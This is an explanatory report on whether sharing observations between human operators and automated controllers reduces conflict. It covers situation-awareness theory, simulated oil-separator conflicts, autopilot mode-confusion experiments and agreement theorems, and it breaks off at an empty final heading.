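# Shared situation awareness between people and automated controllers: does sharing observations reduce disagreement?

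## What does it mean for a person and a controller to share awareness, or to disagree?

A person and an automated controller often run the same plant, aircraft or vehicle, but they rarely receive the same information about it. A controller here is any automated system that reads sensors and acts on the readings, from a simple feedback loop to an AI agent. For example, Wen (2023), in *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, describes an oil and gas separator, a vessel in which crude oil settles while gas rises off it. The separator has two instruments for measuring the oil level. An electronic transmitter calculates the level from a difference in pressure and sends it to the controller, while the operator reads a glass gauge on the vessel. The operator and the controller can both move the same valve.

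Suppose the vessel is a metre tall and the controller has to hold the oil at half a metre. The transmitter reads 0.70 m while the gauge glass shows 0.50 m. The controller closes the inlet valve to bring the level down. The operator, who sees a normal level, has no reason to want the valve closed and may open it again. Either instrument could be wrong. *Beyond back-to-basics*, an Oil & Gas Journal series on running process plants, describes a level transmitter that needed recalibrating and how hard it is to find the liquid surface in a gauge glass unless it moves. Converting pressure into height also requires the liquid's density, so even a working transmitter reads low if the oil is lighter than the engineers assumed.

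*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) sorts conflicts between a person and a controller by where they start. In an observation conflict, the two hold different values for the same quantity, here 0.70 m and 0.50 m. An observation is what either of them takes in, by instrument or by eye, before interpreting it. In an interpretation conflict, they draw different conclusions about what is happening. Even if both have a reading of 0.70 m, the controller may treat it as too much oil while the operator suspects the sensor. In an action conflict, they give the same equipment different commands. Giving each of them the other's reading would at least reveal an observation conflict. Whether it would also reduce the other two kinds is harder to say, and depends on what "sharing" and "awareness" mean.

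### Situation awareness, alone and in teams

Situation awareness is, roughly, knowing what is going on around you. The usual definition comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who set it out in 1988, and the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) still starts from it. The definition has three levels. At Level 1, perception, the operator sees that the oil stands at 0.70 m and is rising. At Level 2, comprehension, the operator understands that this is above the target and that more oil is coming in than going out. At Level 3, projection, the operator predicts that the oil, rising a centimetre a minute, will reach the top of the vessel in half an hour.

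The levels are useful because different things go wrong at each. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's list of errors, which sorts them by level. Level 1 errors include missing data, data that are hard to make out, and failure to look. Level 2 errors include faulty or incomplete mental models and too much reliance on default values. At level 3, people project the current trend too far forward. A dirty gauge glass is a level 1 problem, and a second reading can fix it. An operator who reads the gauge correctly but misunderstands how the valve behaves when the power fails has a level 2 problem, which more gauge readings won't fix.

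Definitions for teams took longer to settle. In *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, Nofi (2000) collected definitions from American military writing and found them loose and often inconsistent. One officer had called shared awareness "a common relevant picture distributed rapidly", which describes sending data but not whether anybody understands it. Later researchers quote narrower definitions from *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force by Endsley and Jones (1997). It defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own job requires. If a captain and co-pilot both need a fact and only the co-pilot knows it, the team's awareness falls short.

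Shared situation awareness is narrower still. It is "the degree to which team members possess the same SA on shared SA requirements", so it covers only the information that both members need. In the separator, the operator and the controller both need the oil level, the valve position and whether the controller is in automatic or manual mode. They probably don't both need the controller's tuning constants or the operator's maintenance rota. Endsley and Jones expected that sharing every detail of every job would only produce noise. A rival school holds that team members need compatible understandings of the situation rather than matching ones, a view that Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) review with some sympathy in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*.

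A mental model lasts longer than situation awareness. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes it as an internal representation of how and why something happens. An operator's awareness of the oil level is out of date within minutes, but their understanding of how the vessel responds to its valve may last a career. Team members have a shared mental model when their mental models of the task and of each other are similar enough for each to predict what the other will need and do. People also use mental models to turn data into comprehension and projection. They can therefore reach the same view of the same data with little discussion if their models are similar, and may not reach it at all if their models are very different.

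A controller's counterpart to a mental model is whatever its designers built in or its training produced. A basic loop for controlling the level in a vessel has little more than a target and some tuning settings, while a more advanced controller may contain equations for the vessel. The National Academies committee saw large potential for mismatch between people and AI systems because they gather information through different sensors and probably interpret it through quite different models.

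### Four things to share, in two directions

"Sharing information" is too broad a phrase to test. The separator's controller could show the operator a raw reading, such as 0.70 m. If it could combine readings with a model of the vessel, it could show an estimate of the true state, such as a level of probably 0.55 m and a transmitter that is drifting upwards. It could also show a recommendation, such as closing the inlet by a fifth, or an intention, meaning its target level and next move.

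An operator who receives a reading can check it, but one who receives only a recommendation can do little except accept or refuse it. Srivastava and colleagues studied this difference in an experiment where people played the commander of a spacecraft in Mars orbit and decided whether to land a probe, with a computer giving its own verdict. Some participants saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle before they saw charts of the proposed trajectory. Others went straight to the charts. The researchers argue that a person who skips the observations has to work backwards from the computer's answer to a reason for it.

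A person's intentions need separate treatment because sensor readings don't contain them. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), an operator and an automated switcher could each change how much of the driving the robot did by itself, and each could override the other. They sometimes conflicted because the switcher wrongly inferred what the operator wanted. For example, the operator might want to inspect a hazard sign when the switcher had inferred that the goal was the centre of the office. A more accurate estimate of the robot's position would not have prevented this conflict.

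The word "transparency" obscures these distinctions. It generally means how much a system shows of its readings, reasoning, plans and uncertainty to the people who work with it. But an influential scheme that Gao and colleagues summarise divides transparency into the system's goals and actions, its reasoning, and its projections, with no separate level for raw readings. A machine can be called "transparent" in one experiment because it showed its sensor values and in another because it showed its plans, so a result from one experiment is weak evidence about the other.

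Designs also differ in which way information flows. Most send it from the controller to the person, through displays and alarms. It is rarer for the person to inform the controller, for example by typing in a gauge reading or entering that the vessel is about to take a heavier crude. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) illustrates both directions with an invented taxi ride. A mother distrusts a driverless taxi in heavy rain, and the car displays the vehicles it has detected and the paths it expects them to take to reassure her. To choose that display, the car first needed some sign that she was uneasy, either from her or from its own sensors.

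In that story, the car received information about the passenger. If she had told it about a cyclist its sensors could not detect, it would have received an observation about the road instead. Research on passing information from people to controllers includes both kinds. For instance, *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) addresses the proposal that automation should monitor its operator's awareness and adapt, and the National Academies list it as an open question whether such information improves a system's performance. The practical obstacles also depend on the direction. An operator has to look at the screen to use the controller's reading. For the controller to use a value the operator knows, it needs an input for that value and a rule for weighing it against its own sensor, both of which a basic level control loop lacks.

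### Agreement, accuracy and joint performance

Wen measures an observation conflict by subtraction, and the arithmetic shows how little agreement proves. Write the controller's observation as the true level plus an error, *x* + *e*<sub>C</sub>, and the operator's as *x* + *e*<sub>H</sub>. The difference between them is

*d* = (*x* + *e*<sub>C</sub>) − (*x* + *e*<sub>H</sub>) = *e*<sub>C</sub> − *e*<sub>H</sub>

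*d* does not depend on the true level, so if both instruments read 0.20 m too high, *d* is zero and the conflict measure shows no conflict. The table gives the possible cases for a vessel whose true level is 0.50 m.

| Case | Controller's value | Operator's value | What a comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | No difference |
| Agree, both wrong | 0.70 m | 0.70 m | No difference, so the error stays hidden |
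| Disagree, one right | 0.70 m | 0.50 m | A difference, but not whose value is wrong |
| Disagree, both wrong | 0.70 m | 0.35 m | A difference, which looks just like the case above |

Endsley and Jones thought the shared error the most dangerous of these, because nothing alerts the people who share it. A disagreement is a nuisance, but it prompts somebody to check. Their example of a shared error is a two-seat fighter whose crew agree on the wrong position and don't notice until a warning sounds for a mountain that shouldn't be on their path.

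Researchers have not settled whether a shared mistake counts as shared awareness. Endsley and Jones count it, as shared but incorrect. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, count only common understanding that is also true. In their example, one person reports five of seven relevant facts and adds two falsehoods, while another reports four of the facts and adds one of the same falsehoods. The two reports have four items in common, three of them true, so the score is four or three depending on whether shared mistakes count. For a question about disagreement, it is better to keep both numbers, since a single combined score can rise either because people's reports became more alike or because they became more correct.

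Maximum agreement can be the wrong goal. In one phase of the Mars experiment, the computer's verdict on the trajectory was right in only 60% of scenarios. Participants chose whether to execute or abort, so someone who judged every scenario correctly would have agreed with the computer 60% of the time. Anyone who agreed more often must have accepted some of its wrong verdicts.

A third measure is joint performance, such as whether the vessel stayed within its limits or the probe landed safely. It depends on more than either party's awareness. An operator who has the right reading but no authority over the valve cannot stop the tank from overflowing, and a crew that misunderstands the situation can still succeed by luck. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) links the performance of human-AI teams to both the AI's accuracy and the person's ability to detect its mistakes. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues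 find in their overview that such teams often perform below expectations, which they attribute to poor mutual understanding. Shared awareness could plausibly improve performance, but a study that measures only agreement does not show that it did.

### How researchers measure awareness

The best-known method of measuring situation awareness is to freeze a simulation partway through and ask the operator questions about it, such as what the oil level is, whether it is normal, and where it will be in five minutes. Endsley's version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers score the answers against ground truth, the actual state of the simulation, and can score agreement separately by comparing two people's answers. Freezing the simulation interrupts the operator, which is one reason researchers study physiological signals.

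Rating scales are easier to administer. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), a study of people supervising autonomous vehicles, used one called the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. But people's ratings of their own awareness depend on their confidence, so someone who is confident but mistaken about the situation may well give a high score.

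Saner and colleagues used SAGAT, an objective measure of situation awareness, with 17 trainees in a military rescue exercise. They expected people closely connected to the organisation's central hub to share more awareness, but found that these people shared less. Although this was a small group in one exercise, the result is some evidence against assuming that people near the centre of the information flow will understand the situation in the same way.

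Researchers measure mental models differently. In one approach, described in *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, each person rates how closely pairs of concepts are related, and researchers then calculate how similar the ratings are. However, an overall similarity score may mislead. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* that some parts of a model matter more to performance than others, depending on the circumstances.

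An engineer can assess an oil-level controller's awareness by freezing the same simulation and looking up the values the controller was using, since it can't answer a questionnaire. The engineer can compare its stored oil level with the true one at level 1, and its classification of the situation (normal, overfilling, sensor fault) with the actual situation at level 2. A basic control loop has only a limited version of this classification, the difference between its reading and its target. At level 3, the engineer can check the forecast of a controller that plans ahead, but a basic loop makes no forecast.

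Here, a controller's "awareness" means its stored values and what it does with them. The National Academies similarly use "self-awareness" in AI to mean a system's ability to track its own performance, not consciousness. Methods for measuring a controller's awareness are largely undeveloped. Wen found that researchers had rarely studied the situation awareness of automated systems, and according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), it is unclear how to quantify shared models when one team member is a machine. Measurement is harder for more complex controllers. A simple loop stores its oil level under a known name, but a deep neural network has so many parameters that, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, it is very hard to extract a straightforward explanation from it. The engineer may have to score the network's alarms and valve commands without being sure how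 it represented the state of the vessel.

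## How does a difference in readings lead to opposed actions?

According to Wen, an operator and a controller can end up working a valve against each other in three ways. In the most familiar, conflicting observations lead to different conclusions and then to different commands. In the second, the readings agree but the two parties interpret them differently. In the shortest, one party's action directly causes the conflict, for instance when an intruder tampers with the controller's commands and the operator tries to reverse the result. In all three cases, moving the valve changes the oil level, which both parties read a moment later. A conflict that began with the commands can therefore turn into one about the readings.

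Wen developed this account with Faisal Khan, who supervised the 2023 thesis, and several other chemical engineers. Their usual real-world example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading while the pilots tried to pull up. Most of their own evidence comes from simulations, and the main one is of the oil and gas separator.

### What a gap between two readings contains

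The gap between two readings of the same level depends only on their errors, and Wen splits those errors by cause. The controller's reading is the normal value plus any sensor fault and any cyberattack. The operator's reading is the same normal value plus any human error and any sabotage. The normal value cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

*d* = sensor fault + cyberattack − human error − sabotage

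Each term is an error in metres and can be positive or negative. A gap of 0.20 m could come from a transmitter that reads 0.20 m high because sand has fouled it, from an operator who reads the gauge 0.20 m low, or from a transmitter 0.15 m high and an operator 0.05 m low. The subtraction gives only one number, which is not enough to determine four unknown errors. If the operator and the controller exchanged readings, they would learn from the gap that something was wrong, but not whose reading was at fault. To find that out, they would need other evidence, such as whether the transmitter's reading changes after they flush it.

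The labels are also imprecise. A dirty gauge glass would count as "human error" in this formula, though the operator did nothing wrong. Wen accepts in the thesis that if the operator also relies on an instrument, both kinds of error are sensor faults.

The thesis proposes a way to tell a cyberattack from a fault. Wen gives each conflict a risk score, and once the score passes half of its maximum, the operator should stop looking for a fault and respond to an attack. Two of Wen's own simulations are evidence against this rule. In both, the separator's controller receives false levels that range from 0.2 to 0.9 m and cluster around 0.7 m, but Wen attributes them to a sensor fault in one chapter and a cyberattack in the next. Since the false readings follow the same distribution, a score calculated from them can't distinguish the two causes.

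### From a gap to opposed commands

A gap in the readings doesn't always produce opposed commands. Wen writes each party's command as a function, *g*, of its reading. Near the target level, *x*<sub>0</sub>, the difference between the two commands is then roughly

command difference ≈ *g*′(*x*<sub>0</sub>) × *d*

where *g*′(*x*<sub>0</sub>) is how far the valve moves for each unit of level. Suppose the valve starts half open, the target is 0.50 m, and both parties would close the valve by two percentage points for every centimetre of oil above the target. If the controller reads 0.60 m and the operator 0.55 m, the controller wants the valve 30% open and the operator wants it 40% open. They disagree about the amount, but both are closing it. If the controller reads 0.52 m and the operator 0.48 m, the gap is smaller, yet the controller now closes the valve to 46% while the operator opens it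 to 54%. The commands point in opposite directions only when the target lies between the two readings.

This formula uses the same *g* for both parties, which implies that if the operator and the controller agreed on one reading, *d* would be zero and their commands would match. But operators and controllers follow different rules, both in reality and in the simulation. Wen's controller responds to the current error, the running total of past errors and how fast the error is changing, whereas the simulated operator responds only to the current error. They could therefore command different valve openings even when given the same oil level.

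Opposed commands also require the controller to have priority equal to or higher than the operator's. Wen makes this a condition because the operator could otherwise take over the valve and end the conflict. Giving the operator priority would not resolve the disagreement about the oil level, however, and it would give control of the valve to the party with the wrong reading whenever the gauge glass was faulty.

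### Three conflicts in a simulated separator

In the thesis, Wen models the separator as a tank one metre tall with a floor area of one square metre and a target level of 0.50 m. The simulation covers 3,000 seconds and contains three conflicts.

At 500 s the transmitter's reading begins to climb, and at 600 s it sets off an alarm. The gauge still shows a normal level, so the operator suspects that sand in the crude has fouled the transmitter. The operator flushes the transmitter at 800 s, and its reading is back to normal at 900 s. The real level stays normal throughout, and neither the operator nor the controller moves the valve. This outcome depends on the controller leaving the valve where it is while the operator checks the transmitter. An ordinary level loop would have started closing the inlet as soon as its reading rose above the target, and the oil level would have fallen.

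At 1,200 s the transmitter's reading starts to fall. The operator also sees the level falling, but the two readings are far apart. From 1,300 s the controller opens the valve further while the operator tries to stop it from opening too much. At 1,600 s the operator discovers that the transmitter is giving wrong numbers and resets it, and by 1,700 s the level is normal again.

The transmitter's reading rises again at 2,000 s, but this time the operator sees the oil falling. From 2,060 s the controller closes the valve and the operator opens it. The operator checks the equipment and finds no fault. At 2,500 s the valve fails and goes fully open, and at 2,520 s the tank overflows. In the 20 seconds before the overflow, the gap between the readings shrinks to zero. Wen rightly rejects this as evidence that the conflict was resolving, since the two parties agreed only because the tank was full.

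Wen's risk score for this last conflict rises quickly. The operator's readings below follow from Wen's figures by subtraction.

| Time | Controller's reading | Operator's reading | Probability score | Severity score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,030 s | 0.52 m | 0.50 m | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2,060 s | 0.54 m | 0.50 m | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,080 s | 0.56 m | 0.51 m | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
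| 2,500 s | 0.72 m | 0.42 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probability score, *P*, is zero until the gap exceeds one standard deviation of the level's normal scatter, σ, which is 1 cm here. For a larger positive gap,

*P* = [*F*(*d*) − *F*(σ)] / [*F*(*d*<sub>max</sub>) − *F*(σ)]

where *F* is the cumulative normal distribution and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the largest gap the tank allows, one metre. For severity, Wen uses the inverse of a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10, which simplifies to *S* = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/10</sup>. The risk score is *P* × *S*.

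The operator seems to have had enough time to respond effectively, but lacked a diagnosis. The valve failed 440 seconds after the opposed commands began. In the earlier conflicts, the operator had needed 200 seconds from the alarm to flush the transmitter and 300 seconds to reset it. Wen concludes from the steep rise that the operator had too little time, but it isn't obvious that a few more minutes would have led to a diagnosis.

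### How much the simulation can show

No people took part in the simulation. The "operator" is a simple control law that moves the valve in proportion to the error, plus a schedule of repairs. Wen leaves out human error, saying it is hard to predict. The results therefore don't show how often real operators would notice a gap, or what they would do if they could see the transmitter's reading next to their own.

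The accident itself also looks scripted. In the tank equation, the inflow of oil depends on how far the valve is open and the outflow depends on the square root of the level, with no term for wear on the valve. Two parties forcing a valve in opposite directions could plausibly break it, but the simulation appears to assume that they do.

The limit of one standard deviation is a more practical problem. Wen assumes that the operator's readings scatter around the controller's with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and counts any gap above 1 cm as a conflict. Under a normal distribution, about 32% of gaps exceed that limit when nothing is wrong. An operator who compared the readings once a minute would find around 19 "conflicts" an hour in a healthy separator. If the two instruments scattered independently by 1 cm each, the share would rise to about 48%. Wen admits that the limit is strict but regards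 the extra sensitivity as useful for early warning. That seems optimistic for process plants, where operators already treat floods of alarms as a nuisance, as Wen mentions. A limit of three standard deviations, which Wen uses for faults, would give false alarms in about 0.3% of comparisons under Wen's assumption.

The severity formula is not based on data. Wen writes "suppose" before introducing both the beta distribution and its parameters. Because severity is calculated from *P*, the whole risk score depends only on the gap between the readings, not on how full the tank is or whether anybody has touched the valve. At 2,080 s the score had already reached 0.77, although both readings were within 6 cm of the target in a tank one metre tall.

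In the separate paper on human-AI conflict, Wen calculates severity as *e*<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 instead. The gap of 0.05 m at 2,080 s then gives a severity of about 0.05, so the risk score could be no higher than that. If the same gap is entered as 5 cm, the severity becomes 147. The direction of the score is reasonable, since a growing gap is usually worse than a shrinking one, but its size means very little because it depends on the unit.

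The most important omission for this report is that Wen never tests the effect of sharing readings. The two conflicts that end well do so because the operator repairs the sensor, and the controller doesn't receive the gauge reading in any run. A fair test would feed the same transmitter drift to two versions of the separator, one of which lets the operator enter the gauge reading, and count the opposed commands in each. The simulation shows how a drifting sensor could lead an operator and a controller to issue opposed commands, but not whether exchanging readings would have prevented this.

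Wen and Khan (2024), in *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, move from measuring conflicts to resolving them, which they say nobody had studied systematically. They reinterpret the ways people resolve conflicts with one another for AI, then use a mathematical model to find which strategies would minimise conflict risk, and apply it to a two-phase separator. One of their aims is AI that responds better to human input in real time. This is closer to sharing from person to controller, although the input could be a command or a preference as easily as an observation.

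They also describe the approach as a route to "intelligence augmentation". Texas A&M University (2024), where Khan works, explains this as using AI to support human decisions about process safety. The university lists errors in human feedback and conflict between human and AI decisions among the risks of augmentation. So the researchers don't expect human input alone to remove conflict.

### When the readings are not in dispute

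In another of Wen's simulations of the same separator, a conflict continues after the faulty reading is corrected. From 2,001 s, Wen corrupts the controller's tuning so that the controller usually reacts much too strongly to any error in the level. The operator later finds and fixes a sensor fault, but the oil keeps rising and falling because the tuning is still wrong. The operator then misunderstands the cause and makes a wrong adjustment. Wen classes this as an interpretation conflict, though "interpretation" here is modelled as a single number that sets how strongly each party reacts.

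In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais distinguish three kinds of conflict between agents that control the same machine. In a logical conflict, their goals contradict each other, such as climbing and descending. In a physical conflict, their goals are independent, but there isn't enough of some resource, such as engine thrust, to meet both. In a knowledge conflict, they have the same goal but different information. Suppose two agents are trying to bring an aircraft to 5,000 feet, but one estimates its altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000. The first will try to descend and the second to climb because the target lies between their estimates, as in the separator.

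The three French researchers were mostly interested in knowledge conflicts about what the automation was doing. In one case, the pilot of an MD-88 airliner set a target altitude, which armed an autopilot mode that would level the aircraft off there. As the aircraft approached it, the autopilot switched by itself from the armed mode to the levelling-off manoeuvre. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the manoeuvre. The autopilot had already disarmed the original mode, so nothing stopped the aircraft from climbing through the target altitude. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm." Comparing altitude readings wouldn't have caught this, because the misunderstanding was about the autopilot's mode.

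In the other case, the crew and the software each lacked information the other had. In July 2011 an experimental helicopter drone was flying to the first of three waypoints when it began to rain, and a safety pilot took over to land it. On the way down the pilot accidentally flew over the first waypoint, so the software marked that leg as complete. The ground station's procedure did not register the change. When the rain stopped and the pilot handed control back, the drone set off for the second waypoint. The crew had expected it to resume the first leg, and none of them understood why it didn't. The software could not detect the switch that gave the safety pilot control.

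Pizziol and colleagues look for such problems using Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark the current state and a change can happen only when the required tokens are in place. One token stands for the autopilot's actual mode and another for the mode the pilot has reason to believe it is in. If the autopilot changes mode and the pilot doesn't notice, only the autopilot's token moves. This blocks any later step that needs the two tokens to match, and an analyst can search a design for blocked steps before anybody flies it. The researchers suggest either requiring both parties to take part in the change or telling the other party about it. They consider telling a person less certain to work, because the person may miss or misread the message.

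Their later experiment with real pilots supports this. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014), ten light-aircraft pilots flew a simulator whose autopilot contained three mode changes that the analysis had flagged. In the first, air traffic control told the pilots to level off below another aircraft, but the autopilot started climbing to avoid excessive speed. In the second, a gust of high-altitude wind pushed the aircraft over its speed limit, and the autopilot disconnected shortly before the target altitude. In the third, the autopilot levelled off in the middle of a descent because its speed protection called for a climb, which contradicted the altitude the pilot had set.

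| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced the conflict | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of levelling off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected near the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

These counts come from the pilot-by-pilot records, which differ slightly from the researchers' own summary. The pilots knew they would face abnormal situations, could recite the autopilot's logic, and had practised recovering from all three problems shortly beforehand. The cockpit also displayed each change. When the autopilot began its unwanted climb, for example, the actual vertical speed appeared in red, but the pilots were busy programming new instructions and most missed it. During the interrupted descent, nearly all of them saw that something was wrong, and all but one decided the autopilot had failed, although it was working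 as designed.

The experiment tested only ten pilots, all of whom met the conflicts in the same order, and it had no comparison group flying with a better display. It therefore can't show how much difference the displayed information made. It does show that trained people can miss a change that is displayed to them, or notice it without understanding it.

*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes an attempt to make operators notice changes they had been missing. Operators were driving a ground robot by remote control to identify a target when the experimenters staged a battery failure, which made the robot head back to base. Three indicators on the screen changed. Nine of the 13 operators were so absorbed in the camera picture that they never looked at the indicators, according to eye tracking. They kept steering towards the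 target while the robot kept turning back towards base. Either the operator or the robot could take the controls from the other, so neither could keep control, much as with the separator's valve.

In a second experiment, with 11 people, the interface replaced the camera picture for four seconds with a message saying that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Nine of the 11 handed control back immediately. The information was much the same as before, so its presentation probably made the difference, although the researchers changed two things at once by hiding the picture and spelling out the reason. The other two said they had understood the message but kept driving because they thought there was enough charge left to finish the job.

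## In theory, when should pooling observations produce agreement?

The two robot operators who kept driving had the robot's information but drew a different conclusion from it. Starting with Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), economists and computer scientists have worked out when perfectly rational parties could continue to disagree in this way. Their results concern idealised reasoners rather than real operators, but they show which assumptions any expectation of agreement depends on.

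### The agreement theorem

A prior is the probability a person gives to an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is their probability afterwards. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither reveals it.

Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires both people to know each other's posteriors, to know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem also assumes that both revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on new evidence.

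The proof assumes, for contradiction, that it is common knowledge that the controller gives a 70% probability to the separator overfilling and the operator gives 40%. The controller's probability must then be 70% in every situation compatible with what is common knowledge, so its average over that set of situations is 70%. By the same reasoning, the operator's average is 40%. But both averages are taken over the same set with the same prior, so they can't differ.

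Aumann also showed, using an example with four equally likely states, that two parties can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. To apply this to a plant, suppose the states are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a pump is failing in *a* and *d*. The controller can tell only whether the state is one of *a* and *b* or one of *c* and *d*. The operator can tell only whether it is *d*. If the true state is *a*, the controller's probability of a failing pump is 1/2 and the operator's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but the probabilities aren't common knowledge, because the operator can't rule out *c*, and in *c* the controller couldn't tell whether the operator's probability was 1/3 or 1.

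### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

The disagreement about the pump ends if the two announce their probabilities in turn. The operator announces 1/3, which rules out *d* for both of them. If the state were *c*, the controller's probability would now drop to zero. The controller repeats 1/2 instead, so the operator can rule out *c* too and moves to 1/2, which matches the controller's probability.

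Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this process always ends in agreement if the parties have the same priors and each can distinguish only finitely many situations. They also constructed examples in which both parties repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of rounds before they agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, unless somebody contradicts a claim of complete certainty. A short stand-off between an operator and an automated controller therefore does not prove that either is reasoning badly.

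*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two parties in such a conversation can bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, using at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about a thousand messages, ignoring constant factors. The limit doesn't depend on how much evidence the parties hold, so it is the same whether a controller has two sensors or ten thousand.

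Working out what to put in the messages is much harder. Aaronson's procedure for imitating perfect Bayesians takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion for the same values, and he accepts that it isn't practical. Ideal conversations are also very unlike real ones. If Bob gives an event a 5% chance and Alice gives it 90%, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to be 90%, on average, once he has heard hers, but few people expect to be that persuasive.

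Since the length of the conversation turned out not to be the main obstacle to agreement, Aaronson blamed the assumption of a common prior, which he thinks isn't even a useful idealisation for understanding disagreement. The assumption looks even weaker for an operator and a controller, because an operator's prior comes from years on the plant and a controller's from its designers or its training data.

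### Weaker demands on the person and the model

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) does not assume a common prior or perfect Bayesian reasoning. Its example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into it, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model predicts first, the doctor replies with a prediction, and they take turns until their predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the true outcome, and the next case begins.

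The protocol requires calibration instead of a shared prior. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Collina and colleagues require a slightly stronger condition, which they call conversation calibration. The predictions must also be right on average for each value of the other party's last message. For example, across all the cases in which the model predicts 0.7 just after the doctor has said 0.5, the outcomes must average 0.7.

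If both parties meet this condition, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases, provided there are enough cases. The limit follows from an argument about accuracy:

- When a calibrated party's prediction differs from the other's last one by at least ε, the average squared error in those cases falls by at least ε².
- If a fraction δ of the conversations are still going, each round therefore takes at least δε² off the overall average.
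- The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so there is room for at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

In this protocol, the parties become more accurate as they approach agreement. They can also exchange recommended actions instead of predictions, and stop when each considers the other's action within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 for exchanging predictions.

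These are upper limits, and most conversations may be far shorter. But an operator who took ten seconds over each of 500 replies would need more than 80 minutes, and the valve in Wen's simulation failed after 440 seconds of opposed commands. A more serious problem is that nobody has shown that operators are conversation-calibrated. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any model conversation-calibrated, but they assume that the human already is. The method also requires learning the true outcome after every case, and an operator may never learn the actual oil level.

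### Agreement that leaves information unused

A staircase lamp often has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when the switches are in different positions. If the operator can see only the lower switch and the controller only the upper one, both will give a 50% chance that the lamp is on. They agree immediately, and exchanging probabilities will never change their estimates, although the two switch positions together would show whether the lamp is on. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, describe the same problem with two coin flips and call it false consensus.

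They proved that it can't happen if the parties' information is independent given the outcome. Two level instruments with unrelated errors roughly meet this condition, because somebody who knew the true oil level couldn't predict the gauge's error from the transmitter's. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) independently reached a similar result for information with diminishing returns, where each piece adds less if you already have the other. The lamp is the opposite case, because knowing one switch's position is useless without knowing the other's.

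Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that false consensus is rare in a mathematical sense. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates why with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that their numbers match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so neither learns anything about the other's roll. If the dice are slightly uneven, with each face having a different chance between 16.4% and 17.0%, each roll leads to a different estimate, which reveals the roll. But the listener then has to tell 16.4% from 16.5%, and rounding to whole percentages would hide most of the differences. False consensus is probably more common among people who read rounded numbers off a display than the mathematics suggests.

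*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines when exchanging predictions does as well as pooling the data. One condition is that whenever a model with both parties' data could beat a constant guess, at least one party's data alone must also allow some improvement on that guess. The lamp does not meet this condition. The paper also proves that Bayesians with a common prior who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear formula applied to their combined data. A weighted average of two level readings is a linear formula, so exchanging estimates should work well for the separator while both instruments are working properly.

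In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied parties who share a goal and must choose an action. In some of their examples, the parties immediately agree on a poor action. They may achieve a utility of only 1/32, out of a maximum of 1, even though ten bits of communication would have been enough for the best result.

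The parties could keep talking until their agreed action will never change again, but in other examples this takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. A transmitter that reads to the nearest millimetre over a one-metre range has about a thousand possible readings, any of which fits into ten bits, so sending the reading itself would take much less communication.

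### A team with one goal and one model

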